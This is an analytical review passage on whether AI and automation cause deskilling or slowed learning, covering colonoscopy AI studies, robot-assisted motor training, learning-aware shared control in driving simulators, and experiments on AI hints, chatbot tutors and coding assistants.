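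Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, a letter with the same title as the study, prefer the term "skill reallocation". They argue that a doctor who leaves some of the spotting to AI may put more effort into exposing hidden parts of the bowel or judging which growths matter. That could be worthwhile if the hospital makes sure that doctors can still work without the machine. But the study measured neither skill, so it offers no evidence that they improved. In reply, Budzyń and two co-authors say their study was meant to generate hypotheses and call for trials to test whether the effect is real.

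### Results from Japan and Norway

Two other groups have looked for the same decline and not found it. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) followed 53 endoscopists for three years at one Japanese centre that had installed AI in half its examination rooms. The researchers matched the patients and compared 4,712 colonoscopies from rooms with and without AI. Detection did not fall in the rooms without AI. Doctors who had been good at finding adenomas beforehand got better, and the others stayed about the same.

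Three years is a much better test of gradual decay than three months. However, the analysis tracked changes after the AI came into use, so it was less suited to detecting a sudden drop at the start, like the one the Polish study reported. An accompanying editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, welcomes the result but notes that the research team included developers of the AI. The editorial also wrongly says that the Polish decline was greatest among less experienced doctors, when everyone in the Polish study was highly experienced.

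*Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), a letter about the Japanese data, points out that doctors in the rooms without AI found more large adenomas than those in the rooms with AI, and found invasive cancer at more than twice the rate. The letter suggests that AI distracts doctors with trivial growths. It seems at least as likely that the patients differed despite the matching, since a doctor is much less likely to overlook an invasive cancer than a tiny adenoma. If the patients did differ, the comparison between the rooms is unreliable, though the trend within the AI-free rooms may still hold.

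The Norwegian study is the most direct attempt so far to check the Polish result. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, had 13 doctors work without AI, then with it, then without it again, over 5,013 colonoscopies. Yuichi Mori, who was also an author of the Polish study, took part in this one. The outcome was the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres:

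| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

AI helped the less experienced doctors while they had it but made no significant difference to the experienced ones. Neither group was significantly worse after losing AI than before getting it. The less experienced group's apparent gain of over 4 points disappeared once the researchers accounted for which doctor did each colonoscopy. Three doctors who had initially found fewer polyps than average did only a few colonoscopies in the last phase, which raised the group's overall rate.

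Pedersen and colleagues planned their study in advance and removed the AI completely, so their result deserves more weight than a study of past clinic records. It does not settle the matter, because the confidence interval for the experienced doctors includes a fall of about 5 points, nearly as large as the Polish one. Doctors could also have become worse at spotting growths smaller than 5 millimetres without any change in the score.

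In the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, Sánchez (October 2026) classes the Polish finding as a "signal", meaning a result from a single study or from a design that leaves room for other explanations. That seems right. The finding is a good reason to run a proper trial, but one study reported a fall and two reported none, so it is too early to say that AI makes experienced endoscopists worse.

### Telling decay from everything else

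A bad performance without the machine can have many causes. To attribute it to decay, a researcher needs a baseline from before the machine arrived, an unassisted test afterwards, and a comparison group that kept working without the machine over the same period. The comparison group matters because patients, workloads and equipment change for everyone. The studies of pilots and endoscopists each lack at least one of these:

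| Study | Baseline before the machine | Unassisted test afterwards | Comparison group that never had the machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ebbatson | No | Yes | No, but compared pilots with more and less recent practice |
| Haslbeck and Hoermann | No | Yes | No, but compared short-haul and long-haul crews |
| Casner and colleagues | No | Yes | No |
| Budzyń and colleagues | Yes | Yes | No |
| Okumura and colleagues | Yes | Yes | No |
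| Pedersen and colleagues | Yes | Yes | No |

The missing baseline is the main weakness of the pilot studies. A baseline would now be hard to obtain, because most airline pilots have flown automated aircraft for much of their careers. The hospital studies lack a group of doctors who carried on without AI. The AI-free rooms in Japan provided only a comparison group of patients, and doctors at the centre were using AI in the other rooms.

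A hospital chain or a logistics company could fill this gap fairly cheaply when it introduces a new system. It would test everyone without the machine, install the system at a randomly chosen half of its sites, and test everyone again without it a year later. The other sites could then get the system. For a robot that schedules a warehouse, the test for shift coordinators might be to plan a morning's work by hand.

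The closest evidence so far on planning and other office work comes from accountants. *Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026) describes a 2018 study, by the information-systems researcher Tapani Rinta-Kahila and colleagues, of accountants who had used an automated system for more than a decade. When they lost the system, they found they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks. They had worked as accountants the whole time, but a decade was long enough for their skills to decay.

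## Learning a physical skill when a machine shares the controls

The accountants once knew how to do the work that their system took over. Beginners instead risk learning more slowly. Researchers have studied this risk in physical tasks such as driving, following a moving target and balancing a pole, where the learner and the machine move the same thing at the same time. The best of these experiments include a comparison group that never had the machine, which the studies of pilots and endoscopists lacked.

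### How blending hides mistakes

The simplest kind of shared control takes a weighted average of two inputs. One comes from the student and the other from an "expert", usually a program that follows a skilled person's recorded movements or plans its own. If α is the expert's share:

action = α × expert's input + (1 − α) × student's input

Suppose α is 0.8. On a gentle right-hand bend, the student steers 10 degrees left and the expert steers 5 degrees right. With right as positive, the combined steering is 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × (−10) = 2, so the car turns 2 degrees right. The car goes round the bend even though the student steered the wrong way. She may wrongly conclude that her steering was fine, or that this car responds oddly to the wheel.

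By the same formula, if the expert's input is correct, the error the student sees in the car's path is (1 − α) times her own. She was 15 degrees off, but the car was only 3 degrees off. If she steers 5 degrees closer to the right angle on the next lap, the car's path changes by just 1 degree, which she may not notice. People learn movements largely from the difference between what they expected to happen and what happened. Blending makes that difference smaller and also misleading, because the machine caused part of what happened.

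Psychologists had noticed a similar problem in ordinary teaching. In a 1984 review of research on feedback, Alan Salmoni, Richard Schmidt and Charles Walter proposed what became known as the guidance hypothesis. A teacher who reports the result of every attempt guides the learner towards the right movement, which improves performance during practice. But the learner may come to depend on the reports and never learn to detect errors without them. Although the review did not cover machines that move a learner's hand, its prediction is easy to extend to them, since the physical help that most improves performance during practice may also leave learners least able to perform alone.

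### Trying less when the robot does more

Help can also reduce the learner's effort, and much of the evidence for this comes from people recovering from strokes. Therapy robots move a patient's arm or leg through many repetitions. According to *Effect of visual distraction and auditory feedback on patient effort*, robots assist the movement because this stimulates the senses and soft tissue, demonstrates a better way to move, and motivates the patient. But the patient may contribute less to the movement as a result.

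*Robotic Technologies for Hand Recovery After Stroke* calls this "slacking" and defines it as an automatic, slow reduction in effort when the error in the movement is small. It doesn't require laziness or even awareness. *Neuromotor recovery from stroke* describes a model in which the nervous system tries to keep both error and effort low, and sets the force for each attempt using the force and the error from the one before. A simple version would be:

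next force = *f* × last force + *g* × last error

Here *f* is slightly less than 1, and the error is how far the movement fell short. When someone working alone pushes too weakly, the movement falls short, and the error brings the force back up. If a robot completes the movement, the error stays near zero and nothing restores the force. With an *f* of 0.9, the patient would be pushing less than half as hard after seven attempts, even though the movement would look just as good.

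Slacking seems to matter for recovery. *A structural causal model for robot-assisted upper-limb neurorehabilitation* describes work by Casadio and Sanguineti, who fitted a model with a slacking term to data from a clinical study and found that patients who slacked more had smaller improvements in impairment. Some of that correlation could arise because severely impaired patients rely on the robot more and also recover less. In the extreme case, where the robot moves a passive patient, neither movement nor impairment improves appreciably.

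Active patients usually fare better in robot therapy. The essay on hand recovery names only two clinical trials in which robot therapy did significantly worse than the alternative. One used an early version of the Lokomat, a robot for practising walking, that did nothing to counter slacking. The other used a robot that moved the wrists of passive patients. *Performance-based robotic assistance during rhythmic arm exercises* reports on two patients whose robot gave more help only when their movements got worse. Slacking would have made the robot help more and more, but its help did not increase over five trials. This shows that slacking can be avoided, but two patients are too few to show how often this kind of help prevents it.

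### A week after the guide has gone

Healthy people also do less when a machine guides them. In *For Motion Assistance Humans Prefer to Rely on a Robot*, volunteers put in less effort with a robot that held them to the correct path than with partners that reacted to their movements. They also preferred its guidance, perhaps because it was predictable enough to rely on.

Members of the same research group then tested what such help teaches. Ivanova, Eden and colleagues (2022), in *Interaction with a reactive partner improves learning in contrast to passive guidance*, had 180 people follow a moving target on a screen by bending one wrist. Each person made one attempt alone and then 20 practice attempts of 30 seconds. Some practised alone. For everyone else, a motorised handle pulled the wrist like a spring:

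torque = κ × (reference angle − wrist angle)

The number κ sets the stiffness of the spring. The reference angle depended on the kind of partner:

- **Guidance:** the reference was the target itself, so the handle pulled the wrist to the correct position.
- **Human partner:** the reference was the wrist of another learner, who was following the same target behind a curtain.
- **Robot partner:** the reference came from a program that tracked the target imperfectly and also used the forces it sensed through the spring to estimate where the person thought the target was. One version was more accurate than the learner had been at the start, and another was less accurate.

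Each kind of partner came with a soft, medium or rigid spring. When the wrist was 10 degrees from the reference, the soft spring pulled with about 0.05 newton-metres and the rigid one with about 3. Everyone then followed the target alone immediately after practice, a day later and a week later, each time on the practised path first and then on a new one.

With rigid guidance, people were almost perfect from the first assisted attempt and did not improve significantly over the 20 attempts. When they worked alone, they made larger errors than people who had practised alone, on both the old path and the new one. With all three springs pooled, people trained by guidance also did worse than people trained with a human partner. The gap was widest on the new path after a week, when the guidance groups did worse than groups trained with any other kind of partner.

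This is slowed learning, and it fits the guidance hypothesis, because the help that worked best during practice gave the worst results afterwards. But only the rigid spring gave clearly worse results than practising alone, so a gentle pull may do little harm.

Practising with a robot partner was not significantly worse than practising alone, and people learned no more from the accurate robot than from the inaccurate one. Ivanova and colleagues conclude that how a partner reacts matters more than how skilled it is. People who had trained with another person followed the new path slightly better than people who had trained alone (p = 0.037), but this result is less certain because only 14 people trained alone. The researchers cannot say what the human partner offered that the robot did not, though it was not expertise, since both people were beginners.

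### Help that leaves something to learn from

If assistance slows learning by hiding mistakes, a machine might help in a way that leaves them visible, for example by making the task easier without moving the controls. In *A Humanoid Social Agent Embodying Physical Assistance Enhances Motor Training Experience*, Belgiovine, Rea and colleagues (2020) asked 32 people to balance an upside-down pendulum by turning a handle. During five practice trials, assistance made the pendulum 30% less unstable, so it fell more slowly but still went where the learner sent it.

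For half of the participants, a humanoid robot called iCub stood opposite, moved its forearm in time with the pendulum, and appeared to be the one helping. In fact the motorised handle gave both groups the same assistance. The average balancing scores were:

| Trial | Group with iCub | Group without iCub |
|---|---|---|
| Before practice, no help | 36.5 | 46.1 |
| First practice trial, with help | 71.6 | 79.2 |
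| First trial after practice, no help | 70.9 | 71.3 |

Scores fell when the help stopped but remained far above their starting level, so people clearly learned something while assisted. The experiment cannot show whether they learned as much as they would have alone, because nobody practised without help. The researchers also excluded three people who had hardly improved, because they judged the task too hard for them, and this raises the average gain.

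Belgiovine and colleagues used iCub because learners might find it easier to separate the machine's contribution from their own if they think of the help as coming from someone else. In the first trial without help, the iCub group had gained more (34 points against 25), but the difference only just passed a one-tailed test and disappeared over all three trials. The two groups' scores in that first trial were almost identical, and the iCub group had gained more because it had started lower. The robot made practice more enjoyable, which could matter for rehabilitation patients who have to keep practising for months.

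Another option is to let small mistakes happen and prevent only the serious ones. *Fake It Till You Make It* (2020), by Bragg and Brunskill, gives the name "learning-compatible performance support" to help designed to promote learning as well as performance. Their method, Stochastic Q Bumpers, compares the student's action with the best one. Let *Q*(*s*, *a*) be the total reward to expect from taking action *a* in situation *s* and acting perfectly from then on. The cost of the student's choice is then:

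Δ*Q* = *Q*(*s*, expert's action) − *Q*(*s*, student's action)

If Δ*Q* is below a threshold, the student's action goes ahead unchanged. Above it, the program may substitute the expert's action, and is more likely to do so the worse the mistake is. A student pilot who banks a little too steeply would feel the result, while one about to stall would probably get help. Unlike blending, this method gives the student full control most of the time, so the outcome usually follows from the student's own actions. But it needs accurate values of *Q*, which are hard to obtain for a task as complicated as driving a car.

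A machine could even make mistakes more obvious. Tian, Tomizuka and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Modeling and Influencing the Dynamics of Human Learning*, treat a learner's understanding of a robot as changing with each observation, which means the robot can influence it. They first recorded 12 people learning to steer a robot arm with hand gestures, and trained a neural network to predict how seeing each movement would change a person's idea of how the arm behaves. The robot then used these predictions to plan, with an objective that penalised both the gap between the person's understanding and the truth and the size of the robot's own interventions.

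Ten other people then steered an arm that consistently drifted to one side. The robot blended its input with theirs in equal shares (α = 0.5). Early on, the robot exaggerated the drift so that they noticed it sooner. Their own inputs came significantly closer to the ideal than when they steered without this teaching.

Tian and colleagues measured the person's input rather than the arm's movement, so they did not credit the learner with the robot's contribution. But they took the measurements while the robot was teaching and reported no separate test with it switched off. A person who pushes against an exaggerated drift may just be reacting to what they see rather than showing a learned skill. Participants did not feel that they had improved or understood the arm better, though they spent only about three minutes with each version.

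### Where help makes the most difference

The most ambitious attempt to combine assistance with learning comes from researchers at Stanford University, the University of California, Los Angeles, and the Toyota Research Institute. It builds on the psychologist Lev Vygotsky's idea of a zone of proximal development, the range of things a learner can do with help but not yet alone.

An earlier version, *Shared Autonomy for Proximal Teaching* (Srivastava, Iranmanesh and colleagues, 2025), used this idea to choose which part of a skill to practise. Fifty people with no racing experience drove two laps of a simulated track alone and two with help, usually with the machine supplying 80% of the steering, throttle and brake. The program then picked the skill that had improved most with help. A professional racing coach watched videos of 20 participants and ranked what each should work on. For those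 who had received strong help, the program's choices agreed with his rankings more than 90% of the time.

Thirty of the participants then practised for five minutes, either alone or with the machine handling 80% of everything except the chosen skill, which they controlled completely. On unassisted laps afterwards, people who had practised with this help were 29 seconds faster than at the start, compared with 11 seconds for people who had practised alone. They also left their lane or the track far less often. One of them remembered struggling during the practice and not feeling any better, but added, "I swear I had improved my steering". This help may have worked where rigid guidance failed because participants fully controlled one input and could see exactly what it did.

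Srivastava, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Proximal State Nudging*, apply the idea to situations, such as being at a certain point on the track at a certain speed. They call a situation "learnable" if help makes a large difference there:

learnability = expected score with help − expected score without help

The program estimates both scores from recorded drives and rescales the difference between them to lie between 0 and 1. The difference should be small where driving is too easy, because the student does well without help, and where it is too hard, because help is not enough. The most learnable situations should lie in between.

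That reasoning works only if the help is limited. A machine that does 80% of the steering could get a beginner through a corner that she will not manage alone for months, and the formula would rate the hardest parts of the track as the most learnable. In the racing study, the highest values were around a tight, fast turn late in the lap, which could be the best place to learn or only the most difficult one. A large benefit from help is a plausible sign that someone is ready to learn, but it does not measure learning.

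The program next compares several possible paths over the next stretch of road. Each path gets a score:

score = *w*₁ × average learnability along the path + *w*₂ × task reward

In the experiments, learnability and reward each had a weight of 0.5. Suppose a smooth racing line has a learnability of 0.2 and a reward of 0.9, while a wider line through the same corner has a learnability of 0.7 and a reward of 0.6. The smooth line scores 0.55 and the wider one 0.65, so the machine nudges the student toward the wider line. An ordinary assistant designed only for speed would nudge the student toward the smooth one.

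Finally, the method reduces its help in learnable situations:

new α = α × (1 − learnability)

If α is normally 0.8 and the learnability is 0.75, the expert's share falls to 0.2. When the student steers 10 degrees left and the expert steers 5 degrees right, the car would now turn 7 degrees left instead of 2 degrees right. The student would see that she had made a mistake. The method is supposed to take people to places where they have something to learn, and then let them do most of the driving.

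Before trying this method on people, Srivastava and colleagues tested it on computer programs learning to land a simulated spacecraft. The programs landed better unassisted after training with it than after training with Bragg and Brunskill's method, plain blending or no help. But it is much easier to plan training for a program that learns by a known rule than for a person.

### Racing and parking

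The 2026 paper describes two experiments with human beginners in a driving simulator. Each had 30 participants in three equal groups. One group practised with the learning-aware method, one with plain blending at α = 0.8, and one alone. All participants drove unassisted before and after practice.

In the racing experiment, they drove two laps alone, two practice laps and two more laps alone. In the parking experiment, they tried to park between two stationary cars. They had two attempts before practice, four practice attempts, two tests from a familiar starting angle and two from an angle they had not met before. No condition was best at everything:

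| Measure | Best result |
|---|---|
| Racing: gain in unassisted lap time | Practising alone |
| Racing: gain in similarity to an expert's lap | Learning-aware help |
| Racing: gain in smoothness | Learning-aware help |
| Racing: fewest collisions in practice | Both kinds of help, with less than half as many as practising alone |
| Parking: gains in unassisted time and collisions | Learning-aware help, mainly from the new angle |
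| Parking: fewest collisions in practice | Plain blending |

The clearest comparison is between learning-aware help and plain blending. In racing, people who had learning-aware help improved their unassisted lap times about five times as much as people who had plain blending. In parking from the new angle, the gain was more than seven times as large. The benefit may be less impressive than these ratios sound, since five times a very small gain is still small. Still, like the wrist experiment, the results suggest that people learn very little from a machine that always does most of the work.

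In the racing experiment, people who practised alone improved their lap times significantly more than those with learning-aware help. Srivastava and colleagues suggest that the solo group concentrated on speed and neglected other aspects of good driving. That may be so, but participants had been told to finish the lap as quickly as possible. Measuring similarity to an expert also favoured the assisted groups, because their assistance came from recordings of experts and had led them around the track much as the experts had driven it.

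This result also conflicts with the 2025 experiment, in which people with targeted help gained more speed than people who practised alone. That help gave them complete control of one input, and the practice lasted five minutes instead of two laps. Everyone in 2025 had also driven with strong assistance before practising, which may have held back those who practised alone. With about ten to fifteen people in each group, chance could explain the conflict too.

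The parking task supports learning-aware help more strongly, because people who had it improved more than either of the other groups. Their advantage was clear mainly when parking from the unfamiliar angle, so they may have learned something more general than a sequence of movements for one starting position. During practice, they had fewer than 60% as many collisions as people who parked alone, but more than people with plain blending. The task reward in the planning score was constant in this experiment, so the machine chose where people should start parking purely by learnability. The study therefore did not test how well the method balances learning against performance.

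For a teacher, the choice between these methods depends on how much harm a mistake would do. Practising alone seems to teach about as fast as any method, which suits a simulator, where a crash does no harm. On a real track, or with a surgical robot, halving the collisions could justify slower improvement. Plain blending is a reasonable choice for someone who needs to park now and does not mind continuing to rely on the machine.

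The paper's participants were beginners who each took part in one session of about an hour, so the results concern slowed learning, not loss of existing skill, despite the subtitle's claim to reduce "skill atrophy". Nobody retested the participants after a day or a week, although the harm from guidance in the wrist experiment was most widespread after a week. The learnability estimates came from other beginners' recorded drives and stayed fixed throughout, so the help did not adjust as each person improved.

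### From shared controls to teams led by robots

In *Learning effects in variable autonomy human-robot systems* (Chiou, Talha and Stolkin, 2019), 20 people guided a simulated rescue robot through an obstacle course five times, sometimes while also solving puzzles. They could steer with a joystick or click on a destination and let the robot drive itself. For ten of them, the robot could also switch between these modes when it detected poor progress. This gave it a little more authority than the other machines described here, though none of them ran a team.

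Both groups finished the first run in about 291 seconds and the fifth about 10 seconds faster. But they let the robot drive itself for roughly three-quarters of the time, and no one tested them on the joystick alone before and after. They may have become better at driving, or only at judging when to let the robot drive. The distinction matters less for what Chiou and colleagues were studying, which was how much training operators need to use the whole system, but it matters a great deal if the automatic mode fails and the operator has to take over.

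The wrist experiment comes closest to comparing human and robot leadership, since it included human and robot partners and unassisted tests before and after practice. But the human partner was a fellow beginner who did not lead, and nobody assigned jobs or set their order. The claim that people learn less when a robot leads their team than when a person does therefore rests on evidence from shared control, which covers only part of what such a team does.

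When a robot only schedules the work, an assembler who fits a gasket badly still finds out, because the pump leaks. The robot should therefore not slow her learning of that skill the way blending would. But because the robot makes the scheduling decisions, she can't learn scheduling from her own mistakes.

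## Learning to solve problems when AI supplies the answers

An assembler who can't learn scheduling from her own mistakes might still learn it by studying the robot's schedules, as students learn algebra from worked examples. Researchers do not seem to have tested this with a robot that leads a team. The closest evidence comes from studies in which people solved problems with an AI's help and then solved similar ones without it.

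### Cheap hints and logic puzzles

One of these experiments used a task much like scheduling. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026) asked 124 adults to put six objects in the only order that satisfied five rules. Everyone worked alone for about eight minutes, completed a 20-minute middle phase, then worked alone again. They saw the correct order after every puzzle.

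The researchers randomly assigned people to one of three versions of the middle phase. One group had no help. The other two could ask a simulated AI assistant for hints, and each hint revealed the right place for one randomly chosen object. The assistant never made mistakes, so bad advice cannot explain the results. A solved puzzle earned 15 cents, and a hint cost 1.5 cents in one group and 2.7 cents in the other.

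| | No help | Expensive hints | Cheap hints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average number of hints requested | None available | 3.33 | 6.67 |
| Gain from first to last phase, in correct objects per minute | 1.95 | 1.66 | 1.32 |
| Seconds per puzzle in the last phase | 92 | 87 | 112 |

All three groups improved, and the group with cheap hints improved least. This is consistent with cheap hints slowing learning, but the evidence is weak. Wu and colleagues used one-tailed tests and accepted results with p-values up to 0.10. In a two-tailed test, the difference in improvement between cheap hints and no help has a p-value of about 0.2. The groups were also equally accurate in the last phase. The strongest evidence of a difference is in speed. People who had had cheap hints took about 20 seconds longer per puzzle than people who had had none (p = 0.01).

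People who asked for hints placed 3.42 objects correctly per minute in the last phase, compared with 3.86 for people who did not. The researchers randomised the price of hints, but people chose whether to ask for them, so this comparison is weaker evidence of the effect of hints. Of the 82 people who could buy hints, 33 never did. People who found the puzzles hard probably bought more hints, and they might have done worse at the end anyway.

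Wu and colleagues tried to deal with this by estimating each person's underlying ability. Their statistical model treats accuracy and speed as two imperfect signs of the same ability, which it estimates before and after the middle phase. It then relates the change to where the person started and to how they worked:

change in ability = *a* + *b* × initial ability + *c* × solo share + individual variation

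Solo share is the fraction of time on each puzzle that a person worked before asking for a hint, averaged over the middle phase. The average person gained 0.67 units of ability, on a scale where initial ability has a standard deviation of about 1. People whose solo share was one standard deviation higher gained an average of 0.125 units more (95% interval 0.002 to 0.246). In practical terms, working alone for one more minute out of the 20 was associated with 1.5% higher accuracy and 2.5% faster answers. The number of hints made no difference once the model adjusted for initial ability.

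Wu and colleagues conclude that the important factor is how much people think for themselves, and that frequent asking does little harm by itself. This is plausible, but the interval only just excludes zero, and it includes zero when the model also accounts for the price of hints. The 75 of 124 people who never asked all have a solo share of 100%, so the model partly repeats the comparison between people who asked and people who did not. The researchers describe the link as an association.

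### Better practice, worse exams

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) describes a much larger experiment, which randomised the kind of help given to nearly a thousand mathematics students at a high school in Turkey. PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning* reports that the study covered about fifty classes and four 90-minute sessions. In each session, students reviewed material their teachers had already taught. They first solved practice problems, then took an exam without notes, textbook or AI.

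During practice, every student had notes and a textbook. Some also had GPT Base, a chatbot much like ordinary ChatGPT. Others had GPT Tutor, which also ran on GPT-4 but had instructions written with input from teachers and meant to protect learning.

| Tool | Practice grades compared with no AI | Exam grades compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT Base | 48% higher | 17% lower |
| GPT Tutor | 127% higher | About the same |

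These are relative differences. If students without AI averaged 50 out of 100 on the exam, a 17% reduction would put the GPT Base students at about 41.5.

Both chatbots raised practice grades, but GPT Base left students worse off on the exam, and GPT Tutor more than doubled practice grades without improving exam results. A school that looked only at practice grades would have wrongly concluded that both worked. An earlier version of the paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, reports that students often asked GPT Base for solutions and copied them, but did not think they had learned less as a result. With GPT Tutor, they more often asked for help or tried an answer themselves.

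The researchers chose who got which chatbot, so their study is much better evidence that the kind of help matters than Wu and colleagues' comparison is. It doesn't show which of the tutor's instructions made the difference. It also cannot show how long the harm lasted, because the exam came straight after practice.

Adults can show a similar drop after 15 minutes. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) gave people a series of fraction problems and gave some of them GPT-5 in a sidebar. The assistant already had each problem and its solution, so people could get the answer by typing "answer?" The researchers then removed the assistant without warning and gave everyone three more problems to solve alone. People who had been given the assistant solved 57% of these, compared with 74% for those who had not, and skipped more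 of them.

The way the researchers selected their data exaggerated that gap. They dropped people who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but weak participants with the AI could reach three by copying its answers. This removed 43 of the 163 people in the comparison group and 6 of the 191 in the AI group. In a second experiment, Liu and colleagues selected people by a test taken before anyone had the AI. The gap shrank to 71% against 77% but was still statistically significant, while the difference in skipping was no longer significant.

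Within the second experiment's AI group, people who said they had mainly asked for answers solved 65% of the final problems. Those who had asked for hints or clarification solved 76%, about the same as the comparison group. People who said they had not used the AI at all solved 89%, 12 points more than the comparison group, although both had practised without help. The people who chose not to use the AI must therefore have differed in some other way, perhaps in how hard they tried. Those who chose hints may have differed too, so the hints may not explain why they did better than people who asked for answers.

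Lower effort may also explain part of the main result. Participants were paid the same whether they were right or wrong, so someone who had got used to instant answers lost no money by giving up. A shift coordinator whose planner has failed cannot skip the problem, and might do better than these participants.

### Programmers who met fewer errors

When an AI does the work, people miss the chance to make their own mistakes. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) had 52 programmers complete two short tasks with Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once, which none of them had used. All could search the web, and half also had an assistant based on GPT-4o that could write the complete solution. They had up to 35 minutes for the tasks and then took a quiz without AI.

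The AI group scored 4.15 points lower on the 27-point quiz, a difference of 0.74 standard deviations (p = 0.010). The paper reports this as 17%, though 4.15 out of 27 is closer to 15%. The AI group was not significantly faster on average, but everyone in it finished both tasks, while four of the 26 people without AI did not.

The gap was widest on questions about finding faults in code, the kind of task Bainbridge worried that operators who only supervise would be unable to do. The typical programmer without AI ran into three errors during the tasks, compared with one for the typical programmer with AI. Several errors that were common without AI came from misunderstanding how Trio works, so fixing them taught people what the quiz tested.

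More than half of the participants had been programming for at least seven years, although Anthropic, the AI company where Tamkin works, describes them as mostly junior in its summary. The group without AI did better at every level of experience, so experience in a field evidently does not protect people from learning more slowly with AI when they meet something new in it.

Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted most of the AI users into six patterns:

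| How people used the AI | People | Minutes | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write everything | 4 | 19.5 | 39% |
| Began with questions, then handed over the coding | 4 | 22 | 35% |
| Had it repeatedly fix or check their code | 4 | 31 | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts and fixed their own errors | 7 | 22 | 65% |
| Asked for code together with an explanation | 3 | 24 | 68% |
| Had it write the code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 | 86% |

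These scores imply that the AI group averaged about 51%, and so the group without AI averaged about 66%. Most of the people in the last three rows therefore learned about as much as they would have without AI. Only the two people in the last row did clearly better, and they are too few to support a conclusion. As in the fraction experiment, participants chose how to use the AI, and stronger programmers may have asked better questions.

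Some people typed out the AI's code by hand instead of pasting it, which took longer but made no notable difference to their scores. This fits the generation effect, because copying code by hand is closer to reading it than to producing it. *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026) offers a more direct comparison. Right after programming, 85% of students who had worked without AI could accurately recall a line of their own code, compared with 48% of students who had used it. At a later test, 41% of the AI users could not recall any line.

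Shen and Tamkin's early trials also show how hard it is to run an unassisted test. In the first trial, 35% of the people who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway, and in the second, about a quarter did despite a warning. The researchers then changed recruitment platforms and checked the recordings. Liu and colleagues asked their online participants not to use outside help, but some may have used it anyway, which could distort the results in either direction.

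### Workers who stayed fast when the AI failed

The best-known evidence that AI help can leave people more capable comes from customer service. In *Generative AI at Work*, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2023) studied 5,172 workers who answered technical questions from small American businesses by text chat. Over several months, 1,636 of them received an assistant built on GPT-3 that followed each chat and suggested replies and relevant documents. It raised the number of problems they solved per hour by 15%.

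The assistant occasionally went down for a few minutes to a few hours, which gave the researchers an unplanned test of what workers could do without it. During these outages, chats took 15% to 25% less time than before the company introduced the AI. This suggests that workers had learned from the suggestions, since chats should have taken at least as long as before if workers had simply come to depend on them. The improvement was small when an outage came a month after a worker got the assistant and larger after three months. It appeared among workers who had followed many of the suggestions from the start, but not among those who had often ignored them.

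Brynjolfsson and Li (2024), in *The Economics of Generative AI*, take this as a sign that the system did not deskill the workforce. The outages make a large loss of skill unlikely, but they are weaker evidence of a gain. There were few outages, so the estimates are noisy. When the assistant was working, chats were only 10% to 15% shorter than before, and it would be odd if workers were really faster without it. The chats during outages may have been easier. The researchers also had no record of whether these chats solved the customer's problem, and a worker who gives up early also has short chats.

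In *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help*, Pardos and Bhandari (2024) randomly assigned 274 people to receive mathematics hints from ChatGPT, hints from human tutors or no hints. Only the ChatGPT group learned significantly more than the group without hints, though learning gains did not differ significantly between the ChatGPT and tutor groups.

In *Studying the effect of AI Code Generators on Supporting Novice Learners* (2023), beginners trained with or without Codex, an early AI code generator, and took a test a day later. Those who had trained with Codex scored 61% on writing code, against 63% for the others, and the groups also scored about the same on modifying code. The analysis excluded topics on which a learner had completed less than half of the training. If learners without Codex got stuck more often, this would have removed more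 of their weak topics and raised their scores, so the comparison may understate how well the Codex group did.

### Why the results differ

Some of the disagreement probably comes from whether people can reuse the answers they are given. Half of the customer-service chats were about payroll, taxes or account access. A worker who sees a good reply to a common question can give it again the next day, so remembering answers is a large part of the skill. In the logic puzzles, the rules change each time, so knowing that an object goes third in one puzzle is nearly useless in the next.

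People can learn a reusable method from an AI's answer only if they read it. The solutions that the Turkish students copied presumably contained the steps they needed for the exam, and Shen and Tamkin's programmers could see complete working code. The customer-service workers had more reason to pay attention, because they were responsible for the conversation and saw how each customer reacted.

They also kept practising without help, because the system offered no suggestions in 30% to 40% of chats and they followed, on average, 38% of the suggestions it did offer. They mixed assisted and unassisted work for months, whereas the students and programmers had a single session in which they could get help with every problem.

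Trying a problem before asking may help too. It would explain why solo share predicted learning in the puzzles and why students did better with a tutor that led them to attempt answers. But no experiment here randomly assigned people to try first or ask first while giving both groups the same help. The two programmers with the highest quiz scores had the AI write the code and worked to understand it afterwards. People may need to make some effort to understand the solution, whether before or after they see it.

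The same tool can also suit some people and not others. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website for competitive programmers, from 2018 to 2025. Among most users, a practice pattern that the paper links to AI use went with slower growth in skill. This was not true of users who had reached elite contests. Among newer users who reached one contest that bans AI, a larger shift towards the pattern went with better results there. The paper suggests that such contests select people who use AI to add to their practice rather than replace it. As with the experienced endoscopists who worked with AI, nobody assigned these users to their habits, so the records cannot establish whether the habits caused the differences in skill.

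A robot's schedule could resemble either the customer-service replies or the puzzle hints. If a warehouse has similar orders and the same staff every day, workers may pick up a routine they can follow when the robot fails. If the orders change daily, yesterday's schedule solves a problem that will not recur, and workers would have to learn how the robot prioritizes jobs, which a list of jobs does not explain.

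### When the machine doesn't wait to be asked

In most of these experiments, people asked for help, so they had to notice that they were stuck and decide what they needed to know. Some of the programmers spent several minutes rereading the instructions and rewriting a single question, and Shen and Tamkin think this may have helped them learn. They expect larger losses from AI agents that do the work with little human input, though they did not test any.

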